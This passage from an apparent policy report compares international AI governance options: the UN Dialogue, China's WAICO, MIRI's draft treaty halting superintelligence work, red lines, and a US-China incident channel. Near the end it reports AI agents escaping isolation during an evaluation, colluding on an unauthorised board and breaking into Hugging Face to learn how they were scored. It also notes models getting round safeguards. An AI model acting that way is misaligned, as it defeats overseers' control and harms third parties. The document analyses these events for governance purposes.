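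The panel reports to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which meets for up to two days a year. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first session in Geneva, along with more than 60 ministers. The United States sent a White House adviser, who emphasised economic growth and AI adoption.

The session produced a summary by its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, but no binding commitments. Several participants in a later Brookings discussion called it the first real opportunity for governments of the Global South to influence AI governance, while others found it abstract. New co-chairs are to seek "common understandings" among governments on priorities before the next session, in New York in May 2027. The General Assembly has not yet arranged any later sessions.

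#### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes that WAICO operates outside the UN system, although UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) listed 37 members in August, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Kenya, but not the United States, India or any EU country.

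The agreement had 38 founding members when China became the first to approve it, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November 2026. It needs only three ratifications to take effect.

WAICO will focus on training people, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and supporting open-source development. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, explains that it may also coordinate rules and technical standards, but only for civilian AI. None of the functions he lists involves testing models or penalising members.

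A Council of all members will decide by consensus if it can, and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. No country has a veto. Two-thirds of the members must attend. If all 38 founders ratified and the minimum of 26 attended, 18 votes would be enough. If only three ratified, two could hold a meeting, but both would have to agree on any decision.

The Council will also set the budget. Each member's share will depend on its contribution class in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, and may take account of its ability to pay. Companies and individuals can also donate if the Council approves and the gift does not distort the organisation's aims. This safeguard matters because Chinese companies could be both donors and suppliers.

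Participants in the Brookings discussion considered WAICO more an exercise in appearances than a source of clear commitments. Their doubts about commitments seem fair, but they were wrong to say that it had few African participants, since ten of the 29 original signatories were African. They also observed that China had so far helped other countries more by releasing open models than through diplomacy. SESEC is unsure whether WAICO will allow real pluralism or lead its members to adopt Chinese standards. Much may depend on whether members have other suppliers. Kazakhstan has joined both WAICO and Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure the supply of chips and minerals.

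### Objections and replies

Critics say a universal body would be too slow. The UN took 22 months to get from the Global Digital Compact to the panel's first report, even though neither the panel nor the Dialogue can impose anything on a government. Negotiating inspections would be much harder. One remedy is to leave urgent work to smaller groups, as Kerry and colleagues prefer, and use the UN to connect them. Another is to let experts work without government approval, which worked for the panel's brief on the OpenAI incident but would not work for binding rules.

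Vetoes are harder to avoid, because the United States and China are both permanent members of the Security Council and either could block sanctions against itself for breaking AI rules. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority for atomic energy and insisted that no country should be able to veto punishment for violations, but the Soviet Union refused. In 2011 the IAEA's Board reported Syria to the Security Council over a destroyed building that had very probably been a secret reactor. Russia and China had voted against the referral, and the Council took no action.

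Supporters can reply that an agency is useful even when the Council is deadlocked. It can publish what its inspectors found, and other states can decide whether to keep trading with the offender. That would have some effect on a small country, but less on the United States or China. An organisation can also drop the veto, as WAICO has done, but the United States has not joined it.

Critics also object that one agency should not both promote a technology and police it. The IAEA does both, and civilian nuclear aid can be misused. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. If members judged an AI agency by how many countries it equipped, it might hesitate to withhold a dangerous model.

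Separating the two jobs completely would also remove a reason for states to accept inspections, because many accepted nuclear inspections partly in return for help with civilian technology. An AI agency could offer a similar bargain by running a model on its own servers and giving members access through an API, without handing over the weights. The agency could then cut off a member that broke the rules, but this would matter little to a country that could download a comparable open-weight model.

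## A treaty to limit or halt frontier development

An agency modelled on the IAEA would inspect frontier projects but let them continue. Some researchers and campaigners want governments to stop the most capable training runs until scientists can show that more powerful AI would be safe. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a 2023 draft, called for a global moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrowed principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The most detailed text now comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the risk of extinction from AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles with a commentary on each.

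The draft treaty targets artificial superintelligence (ASI), which it defines as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether an AI has that capability, so the draft treats any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build ASI.

### The case for a halt

The argument has three premises:

1. Sufficiently capable AI could escape human control or enable mass harm.
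2. No leading developer will stop alone while its rivals continue.
3. A limit that binds all of them would remove the reason to race.

As evidence of the danger, Scher and colleagues point out that engineers do not write a model's behaviour line by line, and nobody can tell from the weights what the model will do in an unfamiliar situation. Developers have not managed to stop current models from lying to users or exploiting loopholes in their tasks, so they seem unlikely to succeed with a much smarter system. Scher and colleagues also cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. These figures are opinions, but the argument only requires the chance to be far above what governments accept from, say, a nuclear power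 station.

People who expect society to adapt deny much of this premise. They think defenders will use AI too, for example to fix software flaws before attackers find them. Scher and colleagues answer that some attacks, perhaps biological ones, may be much cheaper than any defence. Other critics accept the danger but expect AI systems to do the safety research, in which case a short pause would be enough. Scher and colleagues concede that this might work but doubt that the first systems able to do this research could be trusted with it.

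They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Those who prefer national leadership deny that a government needs its rivals' consent. An earlier MIRI report, Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), partly agrees, arguing that if export controls and strong security preserved the American lead, the US government could control frontier development through domestic law, at least in the short term. However, a six-month lead would not leave much time to do so.

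The claim about mutual limits is the most widely doubted. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said at Davos in 2026 that they favoured a slower pace, but doubted that an international agreement was feasible.

Whether governments would comply with a treaty depends largely on what their leaders believe about ASI. If two governments are convinced that ASI would kill their own citizens along with everyone else, neither gains by cheating. If one of them thinks it could probably control ASI and dominate the other, a treaty makes cheating more tempting, because the rival has stopped. That government might cheat even if it believed there was a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. A mutual limit therefore removes the reason to race only between governments that fear ASI more than they want it. Scher and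 colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

### What the draft treaty would require

The treaty is meant for all states, but the United States and China would initially be the only members of its Executive Council. The Council would decide by consensus, so either country could block any decision. A Coalition Technical Body would keep the registers and coordinate inspections. Its director could change the limits in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Taiwan, where most of the world's AI chips are made, could declare itself bound without becoming a member, as it has done with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

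The limits on training depend on the number of operations.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 | The developer submits its code and data in advance, uses only techniques on an approved list, and waits for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10^24 | Forbidden, unless the Technical Body makes an exception, for example for medical technology or self-driving cars |
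| More than 10^23 of further training on an existing model | Forbidden, with the same exceptions |

The ban begins at one hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model. Between 50 and 100 models in mid-2025 already exceeded that level, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit models' capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training, so they chose a low threshold to be cautious. People could keep using existing models, many of which are open-weight.

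Governments would also have to find the chips. Any connected group with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each government would submit a register of these clusters, listing the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Broken chips would still count until the Technical Body had certified their destruction. Companies could keep their data centres and run existing models in them. Members would normally not sell AI chips to states outside the treaty, which would give those states a reason to join.

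Limits on hardware are not enough by themselves, because a better training method gets more out of the same chips. The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on spreading training across unmonitored sites and on better AI chips. Governments would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing the prohibited kinds of research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

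Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but think a halt would fail without it. Their main precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, whoever produced it. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. But they also estimate that millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI, and a small group working on a new method might need only ordinary computers.

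### What would happen to a violator

A government that suspected another of cheating would first notify it. The accused government would have to acknowledge the message within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that did not settle the matter, the Executive Council could require closer monitoring, make the accused state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions.

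Protective Actions include cyberattacks on AI projects, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Outside emergencies, a state would have to try other measures first, such as trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It would also have to state publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and it could not use the action to take territory or overthrow a government. The other members would promise not to retaliate against an action that met these conditions.

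The procedure could work against most members, but not against the two that matter most, the United States and China. The Council acts by consensus, so either country could block a finding against itself. Surprise inspections also require consensus, so either could prevent one on its own soil.

The draft bypasses the veto by letting any member take Protective Actions on its own judgement if it has "credible evidence" of a project aimed at ASI. The Council would review the action afterwards, but the United States or China could block a finding that its own attack was unjustified. In a dispute between the two, each could therefore decide for itself whether to use force.

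### How much training the limits allow

The length of a training run is the total number of operations divided by the number the chips perform each second. An H100 can in theory perform almost 10^15 operations per second in a common 16-bit number format, but it spends part of its time waiting for data. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a thousand chips complete 10^24 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, and sixteen chips take about five years.

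| Chips | 10^22 (monitoring begins) | 10^23 (limit on further training) | 10^24 (ban on new models) | 10^26 (California's threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years | 495 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 chips would need only two years to reach 10^24 operations, because they assume somewhat less idle time and a less precise number format, in which an H100 works about twice as fast. Even two years is long enough to make the attempt impractical.

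The limit on further training looks much weaker. At the slower speed, an unregistered cluster of 16 chips could exceed it in six months, or in about ten weeks under MIRI's assumptions. The owner could take an open-weight model that someone else had trained at great expense and improve it without appearing in any register. Smaller models would fit easily in the cluster's memory. The size of the largest models offers some protection, since 16 H100s have less than 1.3 terabytes of memory in total, under half of what Kimi K3 needs at one byte per parameter.

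Someone could also try to combine clusters. Sixty-three groups of 16 chips, about 1,000 chips in total, would reach 10^24 in about a month if they could train one model together over the internet without losing speed. The draft would count them as a single cluster, but an inspector would have to discover the connection. Scher and Thiergart consider such distributed training a serious problem for any scheme that exempts small data centres.

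#### Better algorithms

Better training methods would make these limits less effective over time, as they would any fixed threshold. Scher and colleagues assume that the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, about the same rate as Ho and colleagues cited. At that rate, a result that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^24 in a little over four years. A developer could then stay within the legal maximum and match a model that California now classes as frontier.

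To prevent this, the treaty's members would have to keep lowering the limits. At the same rate, the largest cluster allowed without registration would shrink from 16 chips to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Inspectors would then have to check ordinary consumer hardware. Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, or nearly two years of average progress. Such advances are the practical reason for the limits on research. If those limits failed, the limit on operations would not last long.

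#### Computation after training

A training limit doesn't count the computing a model uses to answer a question. Developers can get better results from the same weights by letting a model reason for longer, or by running it a thousand times and choosing the best answer. Scher and colleagues recognised that models that improve in this way could undermine a treaty based on training. Their draft lets the Technical Body test for such gains and adjust the limits, but they wanted to avoid policing how people use existing models because that would require much more intrusive monitoring.

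They thought this reasonable because the models of August 2025 did not clearly seem capable of speeding up the creation of ASI. That assumption is no longer safe. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were models in use, not in training, so a limit on new training would not by itself have stopped them. A treaty that began now would probably also have to cover the operation of the strongest existing models.

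### How long it would last and how a state could leave

The MIRI draft has no end date. Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last decades, and suggest conditions for lifting it, including years of proven success in AI alignment and strong controls against misuse. A member could leave with 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. Before leaving, it would have to disable or hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. It could still face Protective Actions afterwards.

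A state worried enough to leave the treaty would be especially unwilling to disarm first. Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Finke's July 2026 paper is about how such an agreement should end. It separates relaxation conditions, which would raise the limit on computing, from termination conditions, which would end the agreement. Finke looked at earlier treaties on warships, nuclear and biological weapons, the ozone layer and the climate, and none listed criteria for deciding when the treaty was no longer needed. They mainly explained how a dissatisfied member could leave, and major powers have done so. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Japan's notice of withdrawal ended the Washington Naval Treaty.

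Finke argues that every way of deciding when to relax the limits has a weakness. A fixed date would be easy to verify, but it would not depend on whether AI has become safe, and developers could spend the last months preparing to resume. An expert council could judge the risk better, but governments might reject its conclusions. Waiting for a period without accidents would give anyone who wanted to prolong the treaty a reason to cause one. The absence of accidents with restricted models also would not show that unrestricted ones are safe.

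Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. This would allow members to respond if an outsider began to catch up.

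The shorter commitment would be easier for governments to accept, but it would also make it easier for them to return to the race. If training efficiency tripled each year, after five years a run at the legal limit would achieve as much as a run 243 times larger would have at the start. The treaty might therefore expire just when its limit no longer constrained capabilities much. Four months is also long enough to prepare a large training run, and a state that already had 100,000 chips would then need only 29 days to reach 10^26 operations. The MIRI draft would prevent this if the departing state actually gave up its chips.

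### Red lines and the Superintelligence Statement

Some campaigns ask for less than a full treaty text. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN in September 2025. It urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do and what people must never do with it, and to enforce the agreement strongly. By early December 2026, governments had not reached such an agreement.

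The organisers give examples of red lines but do not insist on any particular list. A red line on human use might forbid letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. One on AI behaviour might forbid systems that can copy themselves without permission or that nobody can immediately shut down. The organisers expect an international treaty, national regulators and an independent technical body to share enforcement.

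Red lines would sacrifice fewer benefits than a limit on computing, because developers could still train larger models that stayed within bounds. They would also remain meaningful as algorithms improved. Finke notes that a rule aimed directly at dangerous abilities might not need any conditions for relaxing it. But it is hard to know whether a model has crossed a red line. A developer can count operations during training, but may not discover that a model can copy itself until after creating it. Finke also points out that nobody has defined dangerous abilities in a way that a determined developer could not get round. Red lines and computing limits could work together, with inspectors using the number of training operations to choose which models to test.

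The Superintelligence Statement of October 2025 is shorter still. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a campaigning think tank, wrote it, and more than 50,000 people had signed it when the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and there is "strong public buy-in". The second condition gives the public a say even if the technical problem has been solved, which the MIRI draft does not expressly do.

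The Statement does not define superintelligence in a way that a regulator could apply, or say who would enforce the ban. Zvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, defends this brevity by arguing that people can agree on a goal before they agree on a policy. The brevity also helps explain how Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who advised Barack Obama, could sign the same text. Their signatures do not show that they would support registering chips or banning research.

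### Costs and dangers of a halt

#### Lost benefits

A halt would delay any benefits from more capable models, such as medical advances, and some people would die who might otherwise have lived. Scher and colleagues accept this, along with losses to industry and financial markets. They reply that people could keep today's models and that specialised systems could still improve. But much of AI's recent value has come from general-purpose models, whose development the draft would freeze. Whether the delay is acceptable depends mainly on the chance of catastrophe. Someone who puts that chance at 10 percent can reasonably accept a long delay, but there is little reason to accept any delay if the chance is negligible.

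#### A frozen lead for today's powers

The United States would lose its technological lead under the draft treaty, as the draft acknowledges, but smaller powers have more reason to object. An Indian or French developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors for any training run above 10^22 operations. Amendments would take effect as soon as the Executive Council agreed, even if every other member objected. India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which also gave a few countries a privileged position.

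Scher and colleagues answer that a small council can react quickly and that other influential states could join it. The power to make exceptions would deserve particular attention, because if the Technical Body often approved large training runs for American and Chinese companies and rarely for others, the treaty would shield those companies from competition in addition to protecting the world.

#### Secret projects

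A government could sign the treaty and then continue development in a hidden data centre. Scher and colleagues think large sites are easy to find, but they are unsure whether one with 1,000 chips could be found, and it could exceed the treaty's compute limit in a month. But they set the limit below the level they consider dangerous. With 2025 methods, a secret project would need eight years to perform 10^26 operations on 1,000 chips, or about ten months on 10,000. The low limit therefore gives inspectors time to find a project before it becomes dangerous, as long as algorithms don't improve much.

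#### Concentrated power

Registers of chips, approved lists of techniques and official interest in where researchers work would all be useful to an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because the first people to control a superintelligence, perhaps between one and ten of them, might gain unrivalled power. But they also argue that nobody is on course to control a superintelligence, in which case it would not make its builders powerful. Their reply is more convincing for readers who are unsure whether control is possible and want to avoid both loss of control and concentrated power. Courts and legislatures would still need to supervise the new agencies.

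#### War over enforcement

The most obvious fear about the treaty concerns its clause on Protective Actions. Scher and colleagues cite the bombing of Iraq in 1998, the Stuxnet computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. These examples show that states do use force to stop weapons programmes, but neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. A strike on a data centre in China or the United States would be an attack on a nuclear power, which might retaliate even if it had promised not to.

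The legal basis is doubtful as well. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not obviously an armed attack. States that never joined the treaty would not have agreed to tolerate a strike.

Scher and colleagues argue that governments frightened of a rival's superintelligence might attack with or without a treaty, and that stating the conditions for an attack openly makes miscalculation less likely. This is plausible when the evidence is clear, but when it is unclear, the treaty could make matters worse by giving a government a legal argument for bombing a site that turns out to be harmless. Without the clause, the two leading powers could enforce the treaty against each other only through sanctions and similar pressure.

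### Support in 2026

Governments came closer to this position in 2026 but did not adopt it. Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published on 21 September. It warns that AI systems have recently got round safeguards during tests. The signatories did not ask for a halt, but according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, they want mandatory testing and possibly an international oversight body.

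Anthony Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) for FLI recounts that the UN's secretary-general called for "responsible pacing" of AI the same week that President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. Aguirre welcomed the calls for pacing but wanted every country to act immediately by licensing developers, halting the most dangerous work and barring from its market any company that failed basic safety requirements. He singled out recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build more capable AI. A country could adopt these measures without a treaty, but it could not stop a company from training models abroad for customers elsewhere.

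*Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that governments and leading AI companies, meeting in Paris on 9 November, promised to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to warn each other of serious incidents. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) also refers to making advanced AI "widely available to all", wording that does not suggest a moratorium.

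By early September, there were bills in both the United States and Britain to ban superintelligent AI (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). The American senator Bernie Sanders urged world leaders to negotiate a halt (Hindustan Times, 2026, *'Hit brakes, ban superintelligence': US Senator warns Trump, Xi on AI race*). Ten days later, he presented a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and create a federal department of AI (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A permanent ban is stricter than the Statement or the MIRI draft, which both allow development to resume.

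The laboratories' support is mostly for cooperation and testing. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the UN Security Council in September for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, and the Chinese developer Z.ai have signed the call for red lines. None of this commits these companies to stop training if others do.

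The public appears more cautious than either group, at least in the United States. The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* cites a 2025 survey by FLI, which campaigns for a ban. Only 5 percent of Americans in the survey supported unregulated development, while 64 percent thought superhuman AI should wait until it was proven safe or never be built. Finke found little polling outside the United States and Britain, so how people in China would regard a halt is largely unknown.

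## National leadership with limited US-China safeguards

The US government opposes both a halt and the milder international rules proposed by other governments. It wants American companies to stay ahead while it talks to China about a few dangers that threaten both countries. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up an incident channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. This arrangement is much smaller than the one in the MIRI draft. It covers only two countries and limits no model, and neither government has announced inspections or a penalty for failing to warn the other.

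### The American case

The argument starts from the belief that AI will decide which country is richest and strongest. Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins with AI wins" (ABC News, 2026, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led the US side of the AI talks, said in June that the "biggest risk" was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). By September he was warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

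If that is right, international rules seem to put the United States at a disadvantage. A shared requirement to test models for months before release would most hurt whoever had the best unreleased models, and American companies have most of those. China could sign the same rule and enforce it loosely at home. China would also gain a say in what American companies may build.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, rejected global governance of AI in Delhi and did so again after the September agreement. He wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI.

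The administration also sees the lead as protection. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's view that staying ahead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are using. For example, a country with better models can find the flaws in its own software before attackers do. On this view, cooperation makes sense only to prevent outcomes that would harm both countries, such as terrorists misusing a model or an AI system escaping control.

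It is reasonable to worry that China might sign rules and ignore them, but more doubtful that rules must shrink the American lead. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown, while warning that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also slowed development and wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". If the leading companies are going to slow down anyway, a common rule that also slowed their Chinese rivals would help preserve the lead, provided somebody could check that China was complying.

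### China's case for coordination

The Chinese government describes managing AI risk as a responsibility it shares with the United States. President Xi Jinping said in Washington in September that the two countries had the "capability and responsibility to develop and manage AI for good" and to keep it under human control. In November he called again for human control, and also for closer communication and coordination against AI's security risks (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*).

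China also has practical reasons to prefer coordination. It has far less computing power than the United States, and joint rules would give it some influence over a technology that American companies lead. Talks would also let it raise American chip controls, which it has long wanted to revisit. Xi's concern about safety may still be sincere, but "human control" is a very broad aim. His remarks did not specify which systems it covers or what a developer would have to do differently, so both governments can endorse it without committing to any specific change.

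The two governments agree on some of the dangers but disagree about whether their talks should lead to common rules. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI in their rivalry makes it very difficult "to take aggressive action together". Other analysts in the ABC News report thought modest steps were possible and might lead to deeper cooperation later.

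### From Beijing to Shenzhen

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety, following an earlier round in Geneva in 2024 under President Biden. Former officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) thought the talks would give the United States valuable insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities. That is a good reason for the United States to attend, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to reveal as little as possible.

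On 20 September, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Bessent presented this as a means of communication rather than a treaty-like agreement, and the American side kept chip controls out of the talks. Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted, but four days later China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during these trade consultations (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*).

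Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September. That day, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that the leaders had not reached a formal AI agreement. Late that night, the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced the dialogue and the channel. China published a matching text the next day, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirmed both measures. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

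The American text calls the forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI, so it covers a medical chatbot as well as the hypothetical systems that the MIRI draft would ban. The Chinese text uses "AI", although *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's statement that both sides had agreed to use the American term. The difference probably has little practical effect, but the American name could mislead readers into thinking that the two governments had agreed to discuss only machines far more capable than people.

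Bessent described the agenda in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command, and said they would have a direct line for serious incidents. The purpose was to guard against shared risks and prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). He also warned that the two countries' interests would not always align.

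Testing was the most promising item on this list. Two laboratories can compare how they look for a dangerous ability without exchanging model weights or revealing which of their models has it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Kyle Chan of Brookings similarly suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that share nothing sensitive, though he warns that distrust could hold them back. It also notes that China's public summary did not list Bessent's specific topics.

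Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies and shortly after Washington tightened its chip controls. Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed on human involvement in major military decisions. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that they expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

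### Details the governments left open

The American and Chinese accounts differ in several places. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both September texts.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits; Bessent later added testing and human judgment | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
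| Incident channel | Agreed, with no definition of an incident | Agreed, with no definition of an incident |
| Result of the Shenzhen meeting | Human involvement in major military decisions | Xi's call for coordination on security risks and for human control |

It is unclear whether officials held the working session they had promised for November. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had not announced a separate date for the session. Bessent had said that the meeting would advance the dialogue. Neither Xinhua's account of the meeting, edited by Xiong, nor Bessent's remarks the next day, as reported by AsiaOne, mention a session between officials. The leaders themselves can hardly have compared testing methods in an hour that also included trade, energy and Taiwan.

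BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. It does not explain what these are, and the phrase does not appear in Xinhua's account. The phrase may refer to the understanding on military decisions, which Bessent said came with other, unnamed safeguards. Developers cannot follow guardrails without knowing what they are, so the report is weak evidence of any new restriction on foundation models.

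EconoTimes noted on 17 November that the governments had also not said who would staff the channel. The people who negotiated it deal mainly with trade and finance. Whoever receives a warning would need to understand the technical details and be able to reach the officials responsible for cybersecurity, and perhaps military officials, at any hour.

### How the channel would have handled the Hugging Face break-in

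The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, two months before the governments agreed on the channel, provides a realistic test. OpenAI's agents attacked the platform during a cybersecurity evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored.

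#### What would trigger an alert

The answer depends on which American description of the channel the governments adopted. Bessent's September proposal covered national security events. Under it, American officials could easily have decided that a break-in at a private platform by an American company's agents during a test was a matter for the two companies and the police. In November, Bessent spoke of serious incidents involving a country's own models. The break-in fits that description much better, because the description applies regardless of whose computers the agents attacked or whether anyone intended harm.

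China would have had good reason to want a warning, since Chinese models account for a large share of Hugging Face's downloads. If the agents had altered any files there, people in China could have downloaded them within hours. A clear threshold for a warning might therefore be any unauthorised access by an AI system to a service that people in both countries use.

#### Who would send it

OpenAI would first have to tell the US government, which would then decide whether to tell China. A company may hesitate to report an embarrassing failure, especially if the report might reach a rival power. California's usual 15-day reporting deadline would be far too long for a fast-moving attack, and those reports go to a state office with no role in diplomacy.

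The companies could also warn each other directly. Stanciuc cites a report in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that American officials planned to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. OpenAI has called for secure lines between governments and the operators of critical infrastructure. Direct contact between companies would be faster, but they cannot speak for their governments or guarantee that an attack was not a military operation.

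#### What would follow

Neither government has explained what the recipient of an alert should do. A useful alert about the Hugging Face break-in would have stated when it began, whether the agents were still active, which files they had reached and what traces they had left. Chinese officials could then have looked for the same traces on their own networks and warned developers to check their models.

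The channel would matter more if the agents had attacked a Chinese platform. China's security services would have seen hundreds of coordinated programs arriving from American servers and could not easily have told an accident from an attack by the US government. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns of this kind of misreading. He cites Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow as an example of crisis communication, but argues that the United States and China still lack shared criteria for an alert and a shared idea of how to respond.

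A message that the attack was an accident would calm things down only if Chinese officials believed it, and they might not, since a government that had ordered an attack might send the same message. They would be more likely to believe it if it came with technical evidence, such as the addresses of the computers involved and proof that OpenAI had stopped the test, and if earlier alerts about minor incidents had proved accurate. The two governments could begin with rehearsals, in which each sends the other a report of an invented incident and times the reply.

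A government that kept quiet about an incident would face no announced punishment. But the other government might learn of the incident from the press and stop sharing information in return, which would damage the channel when both needed it most.

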